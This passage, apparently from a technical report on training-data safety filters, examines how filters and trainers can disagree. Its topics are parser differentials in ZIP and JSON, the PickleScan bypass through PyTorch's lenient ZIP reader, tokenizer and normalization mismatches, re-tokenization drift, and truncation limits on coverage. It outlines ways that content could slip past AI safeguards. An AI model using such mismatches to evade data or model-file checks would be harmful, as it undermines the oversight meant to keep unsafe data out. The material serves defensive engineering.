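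Two programs that read simple inputs the same way may read more complicated ones differently. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) compared how the network monitors Snort and Suricata and recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD handle overlapping TCP data. Both monitors matched all three operating systems whenever two pieces overlapped. With three overlapping pieces, only Snort still matched in every case, and only for Windows. The monitors had applied their rules for two pieces to sequences of three, but the operating systems did not work that way. Similarly, a developer who compares how a filter and a trainer read a few short test records could wrongly conclude that they also agree on more complicated ones.

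Banning ambiguous input is simpler in principle. The IPv6 standard has forbidden overlapping fragments since 2017, but Aubard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which none of the tested operating systems fully complied. A device in front of both the monitor and the host can also drop or reassemble the fragments, so both receive the same unambiguous data.

Two web servers can also divide the same data into different requests. When a front server forwards requests to a server behind it, many of them share one connection and arrive as a continuous stream of bytes, so each server has to work out where one request stops and the next begins. In version 1.1 of HTTP, the protocol of the web, the sender can either state the length of the content in advance or send it in chunks and finish with an empty one. If a request contains conflicting information about where it ends, the two servers may end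 it at different points. The back server can then treat the end of one request as the start of another, which the front server never checked as a separate request.

Security researchers call this HTTP request smuggling. The remedy is to leave only one possible boundary between requests. The front server can reject any request with conflicting lengths, or rewrite every request in one standard form before forwarding it. HTTP/2, the next version of the protocol, gives the length of each piece in a fixed field, which removes this conflict if both servers use it.

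A JSONL training file also depends on an agreed boundary, the line break between records. The developer can split the file once and give the resulting records to both the filter and the trainer, so the trainer, unlike the back server, does not have to find the boundaries again.

### Disagreement among ZIP parsers

ZIP archives are a good test of how often parsers disagree, because the format is old, popular and loosely specified. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 parsers in 19 programming languages with a differential fuzzer and sorted the disagreements into 14 types, 10 of them new.

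They then made sample archives for each type and tried them on every pair of parsers. Of the 1,225 pairs, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. The researchers showed that someone could use these disagreements to get attachments past email security gateways, change what an office document appears to contain, and alter a signed Java archive without invalidating the signature. They reported the flaws to the developers and proposed seven ways to reduce the ambiguity.

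The figure of 1,221 counts pairs of parsers that disagree on at least one archive, so it doesn't mean that parsers disagree on 99.7% of archives. You et al. chose samples that were likely to cause disagreement, and most archives made with ordinary software presumably extract the same way everywhere. Still, developers can't assume that two ZIP libraries are interchangeable. If a developer picks one for a filter and another for a training pipeline, there is almost certainly an archive that the two read differently.

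Old formats are hard to clean up. Developers often have to support archive features and bugs for long periods so that existing files still open, according to Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work. Python and its packaging tools have had several vulnerabilities involving ZIP and the similar tar format since 2024.

### Disagreement among JSON parsers

JSON is more relevant to fine-tuning, since most services take their training examples as JSONL. A JSON record consists of names and values, and a value can be text, a number, a list or another record. The specification leaves several questions open. In 2016 the programmer Nicolas Seriot published a collection of JSON test files on seriot.ch and found that no two of the parsers he ran on them behaved the same way.

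Repeated names, which caused one of the Android flaws, are probably the most important case for training data. When a JSON record gives one name two values, a parser may return the first, return the last or report an error. The specification permits all three, saying only that names should be unique and that software's behavior is "unpredictable" when they aren't. *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 49 parsers by the security company Bishop Fox, found that Python's standard parser keeps the last value, while a fast third-party parser for Go returns the first. The survey suggests that the specification was probably left this permissive to avoid breaking popular parsers that already existed.

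Parsing a record and writing it out again is not a reliable way to remove such duplicates. One C++ library in the survey wrote both values back out. A Java library returned the first value when a program looked it up, but wrote the second when saving the record.

Parsers can also read the same number differently. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list containing only 12345678901234567. Some parsers keep the number as written, while others round it to 1.234567890123457 × 10¹⁶ or return 4294967296. According to the JSON specification, programs can rely on exact agreement only for whole numbers between $-(2^{53}-1)$ and $2^{53}-1$, or about nine quadrillion in either direction. Chat records rarely contain numbers that large except in message text, which parsers treat as characters.

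Comparing JSON parsers automatically is harder than it sounds, because no parser is authoritative and harmless variations in spelling can look like differences. A line break inside a text value, for example, has more than one valid spelling. Möller and colleagues had each parser read an input $x$ and write out its interpretation. Then a second parser $p$ read all of these outputs and wrote them in its own style, which removed most differences in spelling. If $P$ is the set of parsers and $p_j(x)$ is what parser $j$ wrote, the test with $p$ is

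$$\delta(p,x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p(p_j(x)) \text{ is the same for every } p_j \in P\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since $p$ may have faults of its own, every parser takes a turn in this role, and the method reports a real difference only if more than half of the tests find one:

$$\Delta(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\delta(p,x) > \frac{1}{2}$$

To save time, the researchers first ran the test with a single parser and took the vote only when that parser showed a difference. They tested 22 popular parsers in five languages using only valid JSON, and found disagreements about names, values, numbers and text. A majority vote can be wrong if most parsers share a mistake, but this hardly matters to a developer with one filter and one trainer, who needs to know only whether the two agree.

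The newest measurement, from Kivalo and Ginzboorg's *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (2026), also covers malformed input. They tested 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines, and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the pairs tested. This is lower than the figure for ZIP, but the ZIP study counted discrepancies whether or not they were exploitable. Kivalo and Ginzboorg also audited about 20 open-source projects and found three ways around input checks. One involved HAProxy, a program often placed in front of web servers. Its functions for looking up JSON values returned different results from the servers behind it in most of the cases tested.

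These results suggest that a developer shouldn't count on two JSON libraries to read unusual records the same way, even if both handle ordinary ones perfectly. The usual recommendation is to restrict what the format allows. Möller and colleagues favor stricter versions such as I-JSON, which forbids repeated names. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, similarly requires parsers to reject repeated names, certain malformed characters and numbers outside the range that programs read the same way, so that every program that checks a message works from the same values. Strict parsing should cause little trouble in fine-tuning, because a customer who gets an error message can correct the record and upload it again.

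### PickleScan and PyTorch

In machine learning, the closest published case of a checker and a user opening the same file differently involves model files. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can save a model as a ZIP archive that contains pickles, which are objects stored in Python's own format. Loading a pickle can run code, so a model file from a stranger may be dangerous to open. The tool PickleScan checks these archives for malicious pickles before anyone loads them.

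Two vulnerability records from March 2025 described archives that PyTorch could load but PickleScan couldn't check properly. Sonatype, a software security company, found both flaws and rated each as medium severity. The flaws affected PickleScan versions before 0.0.23.

NVD's *CVE-2025-1944 Detail* describes a case in which PickleScan stopped with an error when it tried to extract a model archive's contents. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1944* traces this to PyTorch's ZIP reader being less strict than Python's built-in ZIP module. The Python module checks an archive's integrity and rejects one that contains inconsistent information, but PyTorch's reader accepted the same archive and loaded the model, including any malicious code. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) covers a related flaw, in which altered metadata kept PickleScan from detecting malicious pickles that PyTorch still loaded.

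PickleScan's strictness was dangerous only in systems that accept files the scanner fails to check. An error means the scanner couldn't complete its check, so it isn't evidence that the file is safe. But a system that blocks a file only when the scanner reports something malicious will let this one through, because a crashed scanner reports nothing. Any irregularity that stops the scanner but not PyTorch then becomes a way around the check. Systems can prevent this by rejecting any file that causes a scanner error.

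Engineers call these two designs fail open and fail closed. Ptacek and Newsham used the terms for network defenses. When a fail-open firewall crashes, traffic continues without any control, and when a fail-closed one crashes, traffic stops. A monitor that only receives a copy of the traffic always fails open, because it can't stop the original. A filter for model files or training data can usually fail closed, because nobody has to load the file or start the training run until the check is complete.

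Failing closed means rejecting some harmless files. The filter will refuse a slightly damaged archive that PyTorch would have loaded, and somebody has to repair it or save it again. In a web crawl, the rule could remove many documents in one format if the filter's parser handles that format badly, so developers should count rejections by cause.

It also works only when the scanner detects an error. If the scanner skips an item and reports the rest as clean, the system has no error to act on. The record of CVE-2025-1945 does not make clear whether the scanner failed with an error or skipped items silently, since its title refers to a crash and its description to pickles that "remain undetected". To catch a silent omission, the system would have to compare the items the scanner examined with those PyTorch would load.

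Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945* recommended that PickleScan read files more like PyTorch does, by using a more tolerant ZIP reader that continues past altered metadata and by extracting and analyzing every embedded file. PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed both flaws. The usual advice is to parse strictly, but a strict checker protects users only if the files it rejects can't be loaded. PickleScan is a separate tool and can't stop users from loading a rejected file in PyTorch. Making PyTorch stricter would also have solved the problem, but it might have stopped people from opening models they already used.

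Making PickleScan more tolerant removes the mismatch only for irregularities its developers know about, and a later change to PyTorch's reader could create another. Rejecting files that cause errors is therefore still necessary after the fix.

A cleaning job also fails open if it catches a parser error on an individual training record and copies that record to its output unchanged, however good its classifier is. NVIDIA's Aegis filter removes records that it labels "unknown" only if the user has specified which labels to keep and left "unknown" out.

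## Different tokenizers and text that does not survive a round trip

A filter and a training pipeline can extract the same text from a record and still process it differently, because each may use its own tokenizer. The two tokenizers may split the text into tokens at different places, and one may alter the text before splitting it. Even a single tokenizer can cause a mismatch, because decoding tokens into text and encoding that text again doesn't always return the original tokens.

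### How tokenizers divide a word

A subword tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, from single characters to whole words, and represents any input as a series of these pieces. Developers build the vocabulary from sample text before they train the model. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes three common methods. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with small units and keeps merging the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. WordPiece also merges pieces, but picks the merges that make the sample text most probable. Unigram starts with a very large set of candidates and removes the least useful ones.

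How a tokenizer splits text also depends on its sample text and the rules for preparing it. A tokenizer built from web pages may have a single token for the typo "teh", while one built from edited text would probably split it. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", but Qwen 3's treats every digit separately. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022) gives an example of two methods splitting an ordinary word differently: BPE splits "saturated" into "sat" and "urated", while Unigram splits it into "sat", "ur" and "ated".

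Tokenizers also differ in how much text each token covers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 GB of text with ByT5's tokenizer (which treats each byte as a token), 278 GB with Comma's, and 471 GB with Gemma-2's. A limit of 1,000 tokens would therefore cover nearly five times as much text with Gemma-2's tokenizer as with ByT5's.

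Some tokenizers can't represent every character. Most recent ones can, because they can fall back on the 256 possible bytes. The tokenizer for the multilingual model mBERT replaces a character it lacks with a general "unknown" token, and TokenMonster's ignores the character. The tokenizer for the older model T5 can't represent curly braces, so a filter built on T5 would be poorly suited to judging code in languages that use them, even if its classifier were good.

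### Normalization before tokenizing

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often allows several ways to write what a reader would consider the same text. For example, the letter é can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) distinguishes canonically equivalent sequences, which have the same meaning and appearance, from compatible sequences, which may look different but have the same meaning in certain contexts.

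Normalization converts all variants of the same text to one form. NFC combines a letter and its accent where possible, and NFD separates them. NFKC also replaces compatibility characters, such as superscript digits, with ordinary ones, which can change a text's meaning. For example, it turns "2³ = 8" into "23 = 8".

The tokenizer library *SentencePiece* (2018) applies NFKC Unicode normalization by default and lets developers replace or extend the rules. Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten apply no Unicode normalization, two use NFC, one uses NFD, and one (XGLM's) uses NFKC. The XGLM and mBERT tokenizers also reduce tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space. This can destroy the meaning of a Python program, because indentation determines which lines belong together.

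Normalization is often useful in a filter because it lets a keyword rule match "café" in either spelling. The risk arises when the training pipeline handles normalization differently. If the filter's tokenizer applies NFKC and the target model's doesn't, the classifier judges "23 = 8" and the model learns "2³ = 8". If only the target model's tokenizer applies it, the model learns the false equation after the filter has judged the correct one. Reading the stored file wouldn't reveal either problem, since the change happens inside a tokenizer.

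### Two kinds of round trip

A round trip can start from text or from tokens. If $x$ is a text and $t$ is a sequence of tokens, the two conditions for a perfect round trip are

$$\text{decode}(\text{encode}(x)) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{encode}(\text{decode}(t)) = t.$$

The first condition fails when the tokenizer loses or alters characters. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures this in two ways. The exact-match rate is the share of texts that come back unchanged. The character error rate is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the original text into the returned text, divided by the length of the original. When NFKC changes "2³ = 8" to "23 = 8", the error rate is one edit in six characters, or about 17%. A developer can run the same test on a filter's tokenizer to see how much of a dataset the classifier receives in altered form.

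The second condition can fail even if the first always holds. A word of $n$ characters can be cut in $2^{n-1}$ ways, and every cut that leaves only pieces from the vocabulary is a possible tokenization. BPE vocabularies allow many of these because small pieces stay in the vocabulary after BPE merges them into larger ones. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives an example from the model Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary has tokens for "The", "T" and "he". The encoder always uses the single token "The", but a model that generates text one token at a time may produce "T" and then "he". Both decode to "The", and encoding this text again gives the single token. Models that work on single bytes avoid this ambiguity because each string has only one encoding.

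*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proves that its tokenizer returns every valid Unicode text unchanged, apart from an optional space at the start, and a test on 206,448 sentences in 204 languages found no exception. The guarantee covers tokens that came from the encoder, but not every sequence a model might generate, some of which may not decode to valid characters.

For text written by people, usually only the first round trip matters, because the training pipeline encodes the text once and no earlier tokens exist. The second round trip matters when a model generated the data.

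### Tokens the model never produced

Most measurements of the second problem concern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and the trainer makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The trainer therefore needs the exact tokens the model generated. However, many programs that let a model act as an agent, for example by using a calculator, communicate with it through interfaces that traditionally returned only text, so the trainer has to encode the stored text again.

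vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by developers of software for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". When the trainer encodes the word again, it gets "HAV" and "ING", and it adjusts the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose. The post also lists two causes that can change the text itself. Software may parse a tool call and write it out again with different spacing, or it may render the conversation with a different chat template.

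Dong and Qin measured how often re-encoding changes the tokens but not the text. They tested four models in three settings: three-digit addition, and school-level math word problems with and without a chat template. For each of the 12 combinations, the model generated eight answers to each of 256 prompts, giving 2,048 completions. They then decoded every completion, re-encoded the text and compared the new tokens with the originals. The table shows the share of completions that changed.

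| Model | Addition | Word problems | Word problems with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced 193 of the 219 completions that changed. An affected completion differed in only 2.6 of its sampled tokens on average, and re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. Most changes were merges, such as "T" and "he" becoming "The". Of 274 altered stretches, 201 had fewer tokens after re-encoding, 65 had the same number with a boundary in a different place, and 8 had more.

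Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, found much higher rates. They studied ways to embed a hidden signal in a model's choice of tokens. Whoever checks for the signal receives only the text and must encode it to recover the tokens, so a different tokenization can corrupt the result. They generated 1,000 texts for each of three models and five lengths. With Llama-2-7b, fewer than 0.3% of tokens were inconsistent at every length, yet 33.6% of the 200-token texts contained at least one inconsistency.

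The two figures are compatible because a long text has many chances to go wrong. If each token were inconsistent with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one inconsistency among $n$ tokens would be

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this formula to the measured token rates for Llama-2-7b and compares the results with the measured text rates.

| Tokens in text | Inconsistent tokens | Affected texts by the formula | Affected texts measured |
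|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.176% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.204% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.215% | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| 200 | 0.228% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
| 400 | 0.223% | 59.1% | 53.0% |

The token rate barely changes with length, but the text rate rises above 50%. The formula slightly overestimates the text rate because inconsistent tokens come in groups. When "no" and "body" turn into the single token "nobody", Yan and Murawaki count three inconsistent tokens, two before re-encoding and one after, but only one text is affected. Grouping had a stronger effect in the other two models. At 200 tokens, the Japanese model Swallow-7b had a token rate of 0.157% and a text rate of 15.5%, and Qwen2.5-7b, tested in Chinese, had rates of 0.400% and 39.4%.

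Several differences may explain why Dong and Qin found rates near zero while Yan and Murawaki found rates above 30%. Dong and Qin used instruction-tuned models on narrow math tasks, while Yan and Murawaki had base models continue web text. Dong and Qin also excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, and Yan and Murawaki's data suggest that the tokens that cause inconsistencies tend to be unlikely. In Yan and Murawaki's study, Llama-2-7b often generated markers for the start or end of a text, which caused lasting inconsistencies under the tokenizer's default settings. Dong and Qin left out a few completions with a similar problem, in which Llama had spelled out the name of a special token. Developers would have to measure the rate in their own pipelines, because neither study's figure is likely to apply directly.

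Some inconsistencies disappear as the text grows. Yan and Murawaki found that 88% of the tokens that caused a mismatch when Qwen2.5-7b generated them no longer did so by the end of the text. The figure was 82% for Swallow-7b and 9% for Llama-2-7b. Qwen and Swallow often generated tokens that held only part of a character, which can't decode properly until the rest arrives. A tool that checks text while a model is still generating it would flag many mismatches that a check of the finished text would not.

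### What re-encoding does to training

The change in tokens can affect what a model learns, at least when it happens often enough. Dong and Qin computed two training updates from the same batch of answers and the same starting weights, one with the original tokens and one after splitting about one token in 25. The text and the scores were the same. The two updates differed 0.556 times as much as updates from two unrelated batches.

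This shows that training is sensitive to how software divides a text, but splitting one token in 25 is about 50 times the highest rate Dong and Qin found in practice. The effect on a finished model is also uncertain. In 18 pairs of longer training runs, they split a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 pairs, but the average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true advantage could be zero.

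For a safety filter that judges text, this tokenization mismatch is less serious than a parser differential that hides a passage, because the filter still receives every word the trainer uses. It matters more if the filter labels each token, since a label for the filter's third token is useless when the trainer's third token covers different letters.

### The token-in, token-out rule

Developers of reinforcement-learning systems have responded with a rule called token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states it as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The training program keeps the conversation as one growing list of tokens. When the model calls a calculator, the program decodes the call to find out what to compute, then discards the text. It encodes only the calculator's result and appends the new tokens to the list. It can set the loss mask as it adds tokens, with 1 for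 the model's tokens and 0 for all others, so it doesn't have to work out their source later.

LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* defines the rule more formally. If $p_k$ is the tokens the model receives in turn $k$ and $r_k$ is its response, then $p_k$ must begin with exactly $p_{k-1}$ followed by $r_{k-1}$, so nothing the model has already read or written may change between turns.

This works only if the software passes token numbers along. vLLM added an option to return them with the usual text. Fireworks AI's *Agentic RL* documents the rule for customers of a commercial training service. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an open-source training system in which a server between the agent and the model keeps the tokens. The agent exchanges ordinary messages with the server, which overrides any token numbers the agent supplies.

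Miles also checks its token list against a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. Comparing only token numbers would flag harmless differences, such as "The" being split into "T" and "he". Miles instead compares the special tokens that separate the messages, then decodes the tokens between them and compares the text. LMSYS treats differences in the model's own messages as unavoidable and only logs them. A difference anywhere else counts as a bug, because the software should produce those parts the same way every time.

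The rule is hard to apply when an agent rewrites its history. Some coding agents replace dozens of old turns with a short summary when the conversation gets too long, so the tokens the model receives are no longer the ones it generated. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt with a loss mask of 0. This keeps the training correct, but it may leave only a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands.

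Agents may also return old messages slightly altered, for example with different spacing in a tool call. Miles lets users choose how closely a returned message must match the stored one. The loosest built-in setting compares only the role and the visible text, and ignores tool calls. RadixArk warns that the trainer may then keep a tool call that the agent never made, without any error message.

In token-in, token-out training, the model learns from the list of tokens, and the message log is kept only for convenience. A filter for such data should therefore check text decoded from the tokens. The log may differ from that text because, according to vLLM, software that parses tool calls sometimes corrects the model's mistakes. A filter that read the log would then check the corrected call while the trainer used the faulty one.

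The same applies to services like Thinking Machines', whose customers send token numbers directly. Such a service can decode each record, encode the text again and flag any difference. This takes little time. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) ran a similar check after every generated token, and it took 139 milliseconds for a 200-token text, or about 1.2% of the generation time. A service would need only one check per finished record. But it couldn't treat every difference as suspicious, because data generated by a language model naturally contains some differences.

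### Filters with their own tokenizer

Most filters, like NVIDIA's Aegis, don't use the target model's tokens. If the filter's own tokenizer encodes and decodes the text without changing it, the classifier has received all of it. The classifier may still misjudge the text, because a tokenizer that breaks an unusual word into rare fragments gives it little information about that word.

*TokenBreak* (2025) found that some text classifiers misclassified altered wording that the target model still interpreted correctly, and that this depended on the tokenizer family.

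Altıntaş and colleagues provide broader evidence that tokenizers affect how well a model copes with irregular text. They trained models that differ only in their tokenizers, so differences in the results come from tokenization. They asked the models simple multiple-choice questions, first in clean form and then with changes such as typing errors or missing accents. The models with ByT5's and TokenMonster's tokenizers lost substantially less accuracy than those with standard subword tokenizers, and the pattern persisted in larger models. Typing errors and similar noise reduced accuracy more in languages other than English.

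These tests measured general knowledge rather than safety classification, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a filter. They do suggest that developers should test a filter on misspelled and multilingual text as well as on clean English. Giving the filter the target model's tokenizer would make their inputs match, but it wouldn't ensure that both models interpret those inputs equally well.

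### Transferring labels between tokenizers

When a filter and a trainer use different tokenizers, the filter needs to match its tokens to the trainer's only if it flags individual tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford faced this problem when they filtered medical content token by token. Their first labels applied to the tokens of Google's Gemma model, but the models they wanted to train used a different tokenizer.

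Character positions provide a common measure. Suppose that token $i$ of the first tokenizer covers characters $a_i$ to $b_i$, and token $j$ of the second covers characters $c_j$ to $d_j$. The two overlap if

$$a_i \le d_j \quad\text{and}\quad c_j \le b_i.$$

Rathi and Radford used a cautious rule: if a flagged token overlaps any part of a new token, the whole new token gets the flag. For example, suppose a filter with the Unigram tokenizer has flagged only "ated" in "saturated", and the training pipeline uses the BPE tokenizer, which divides the word differently. Every BPE token that contains any part of "ated" then gets the flag.

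| New token | Characters | Overlap with the flagged characters 6–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 1–3 | none | not flagged |
| urated | 4–9 | 6–9 | flagged |

The flag now covers six letters, although the filter flagged only four. A less cautious rule might flag a new token only if all its characters were flagged. It would leave "urated" unflagged, and the model would train on the four letters the filter had flagged. The cautious rule can't miss flagged text this way, because every character belongs to some new token and one flagged character is enough to flag the whole token.

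The rule adds at most part of a token at each end of a continuous flagged passage, because only the first and last new tokens can extend beyond it. This hardly matters for a flagged paragraph, but it can matter if a filter flags many single words or fragments. Repeated transfers can also make the flags spread. If someone transferred the labels for "saturated" back to the Unigram tokenizer, "urated" would overlap both "ur" and "ated", and "ur" would get a flag that it didn't originally have. It is safer to keep the original labels and start each transfer from them.

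Rathi and Radford had to transfer labels only once, on the documents they used to train their classifier. The classifier learned to label the new tokenizer's tokens, so they didn't have to convert its output for the rest of the training data.

Character positions are reliable only if both tokenizers count characters in the same version of the text. "Café au lait" has 12 characters when é is a single character and 13 when the accent is separate. A label for "lait" would cover characters 9 to 12 in the first version. In the second, those positions hold a space and "lai", so the final "t" could go unlabeled if it were a separate token. The software therefore has to count positions in the original text or record how normalization moved them.

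Some tokens also begin or end in the middle of a character, because many characters take up several bytes and a byte-level tokenizer can split those bytes between tokens. One of Meister's tests measures the share of characters that a tokenizer splits this way. For such tokenizers, the same overlap rule works with byte positions.

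## Truncation and chunking of long documents

A safety filter and a training pipeline can receive identical text from a document and still use different amounts of it. Each has a length limit and a rule for documents that exceed it. Truncation drops the excess text, while chunking splits the document into pieces and processes each one separately.

### Why the limits differ

A trainer's limit depends mainly on available memory and on how much text the finished model should handle at once. It can be very high. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) describes selecting training data from 3 million documents of at least 128,000 tokens each.

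A filter has to process the whole raw collection, including everything it will reject, so its developers care more about speed. Many filters use small BERT-type models, and the original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Developers who build on an existing model usually inherit its limit. For example, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates web pages for educational value, builds on one of a family of models from the data company Snowflake. Most of these accept 512 tokens, though one accepts 2,048, or 8,192 with a change of settings.

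Longer windows take more time to process. *Meta-rater* (2025) compared versions of ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, that read up to about 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. On one graphics processor, the 2,000-token version processed 479 texts per second and the 8,000-token version processed 326. Their F1 scores were within half a point of each other. However, these models rated how much expertise a text requires, which probably doesn't change much within a document, so the opening is a good guide to the rest.

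*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that increasing the window of a classifier for harmful web pages from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 score from 83% to 85%. Neither study reported results for long documents separately, so an average over mostly short texts could hide a larger effect on long ones.

Some models also judge long texts less reliably. *QuRating* (2024) used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of documents and found that, when the documents were long, the model's choice tended to depend on the order in which they appeared. It therefore limited the segments to 512 tokens. Newer models accept much longer inputs. The NVIDIA safety model that takes a prompt, a response and a policy accepts 128,000 tokens, so the reason to use a short window is now mostly cost.

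### A filter that truncates and a filter that chunks

The FineWeb-Edu classifier is a quality classifier, not a safety filter, but its treatment of long documents is unusually well documented. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a thread on the model's discussion page, the user divonysus asked what happens to documents over the limit. The Hugging Face team replied that it truncates them to the model's context length. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, which documents a version for large datasets, gives the default maximum as 512 tokens, so a longer page is scored only on its opening.

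Truncation is often good enough for sorting documents by topic or quality. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) found truncation to 512 tokens an effective baseline in many cases, but noted that the information needed to classify a document isn't always in those tokens. The researchers tried adding up to 512 tokens of sentences from the document, chosen by a ranking algorithm or at random.

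Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a training dataset made from PDFs. Its classifiers scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If the document had more than 10,000 characters, they also scored the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher score.

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built splits long documents into chunks rather than truncating them. Its keyword search covers the whole document, so only the second stage, a ModernBERT classifier with a window of 8,192 tokens, needs chunking. If a document is longer than the window, the filter scores every chunk and flags the document if any score exceeds the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues preferred ModernBERT to two older models that performed worse, and they thought its longer window probably explained the difference in performance.

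The classifier's threshold was set at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very cautious. In the last phase of pretraining, the classifier rejected about 53% of the documents that the keyword search had passed to it, or 4.96% of all documents. With a threshold of 0.5, the removal rate was 2.02% of all documents.

The study's main result is that its filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted further training on the filtered topic for up to 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use information about the topic when a prompt supplied it.

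The result doesn't show how much the chunking contributed. A model trained on data filtered by keywords alone averaged 29.9% on two tests of the unwanted knowledge, compared with 30.4% for a model whose last training phase also used the classifier and 39.7% for the unfiltered model. The classifier helped by returning harmless documents to the training data. The model trained with the classifier averaged 57.9% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for the keyword-only model.

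Chunking also took little computation. Running the classifier on the pretraining documents that the keyword search passed to it took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the model. If those documents were of average length, scoring every pretraining document in full would have taken about 2.6%.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of trained tokens that the filter scored. If $T$ is the set of tokens that the model receives in training and $F$ is the set that the filter scored, then

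$$C = \frac{|T \cap F|}{|T|}.$$

If the tokenizers differ, the developer can count the trainer's tokens and match them to the filter's by character position.

The table shows how much of a 20,000-token beekeeping manual (about 100,000 characters) would be covered under four filter designs and two trainer limits, assuming both tokenizers divide it the same way. OpenAI's fine-tuning service would use the whole manual, while Hugging Face's trainer would by default keep only the first 1,024 tokens.

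| What the filter scores | Trainer uses all 20,000 tokens | Trainer keeps the first 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens (FineWeb-Edu) | 2.6% | 50% |
| First 6,000 characters (Aegis) | 6% | 100% |
| First and last 2,048 tokens (FinePDFs) | 20.5% | 100% |
| Every chunk (Deep Ignorance) | 100% | 100% |

NVIDIA also sets a maximum of 4,096 tokens for Aegis, but in ordinary English the character limit takes effect long before that.

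Coverage depends on both the filter and the trainer, so changing the trainer's limit can change coverage even if the filter stays the same. A developer who tests the Aegis filter with a 1,024-token trainer would measure full coverage of this manual. If a colleague later raised the trainer's limit to include the whole manual, coverage would fall to 6%.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the filter judges text that the trainer discards, and coverage doesn't measure it. If the filter scores every chunk and the trainer keeps 1,024 tokens, about 95% of the scored text has no effect on training but could still cause the filter to reject the document. A developer can measure this mismatch separately as the share of scored tokens that the trainer uses.

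For a whole dataset, it matters whether the developer counts documents or tokens. *Meta-rater* estimated document lengths in SlimPajama, a large public pretraining dataset:

| Measure | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 265 |
| Median | 610 |
| Mean | 1,339 |
| 95th percentile | 3,943 |
| 99th percentile | 12,529 |

A 512-token window holds fewer than half of these documents in full, and an even smaller share of their tokens. A quarter of the documents have at most 265 tokens and the others contribute at most 512 each, so the filter scores an average of at most $0.25 \times 265 + 0.75 \times 512 \approx 450$ tokens per document, or 34% of the mean length.

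A filter window of 4,096 tokens holds more than 95% of the documents in full. But each document in the longest 1% has at least 12,529 tokens, so at least 8,433 of them fall outside the window. If the trainer uses every document in full, the tokens missed in this 1% alone average at least 84 per document across the whole dataset, or about 6% of all tokens. Developers should therefore report coverage by tokens as well as by documents.

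A filter can read an entire document and still misclassify it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* also tested Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, by splitting each web page into 500-character chunks and taking the highest score. This method read every page in full but found only 51% of the toxic pages. The paper attributes the weak performance to Perspective API's training, which focused on hate, sexual content and bias, while the test included other kinds of harm.

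### Windows, boundaries and false alarms

A chunk boundary can divide a sentence or an argument, so the filter may score both halves without ever receiving the whole. Developers can reduce this problem by letting the windows overlap. Suppose each window has $w$ tokens and a new one starts every $s$ tokens, with $s$ no larger than $w$. Whatever token a passage begins with, some window started at most $s-1$ tokens earlier. That window has at least $w-(s-1)$ tokens left, so any passage of up to

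$$w - s + 1$$

tokens lies whole in some window. A document of $N$ tokens, where $N$ is greater than $w$, needs

$$n = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{N-w}{s} \right\rceil$$

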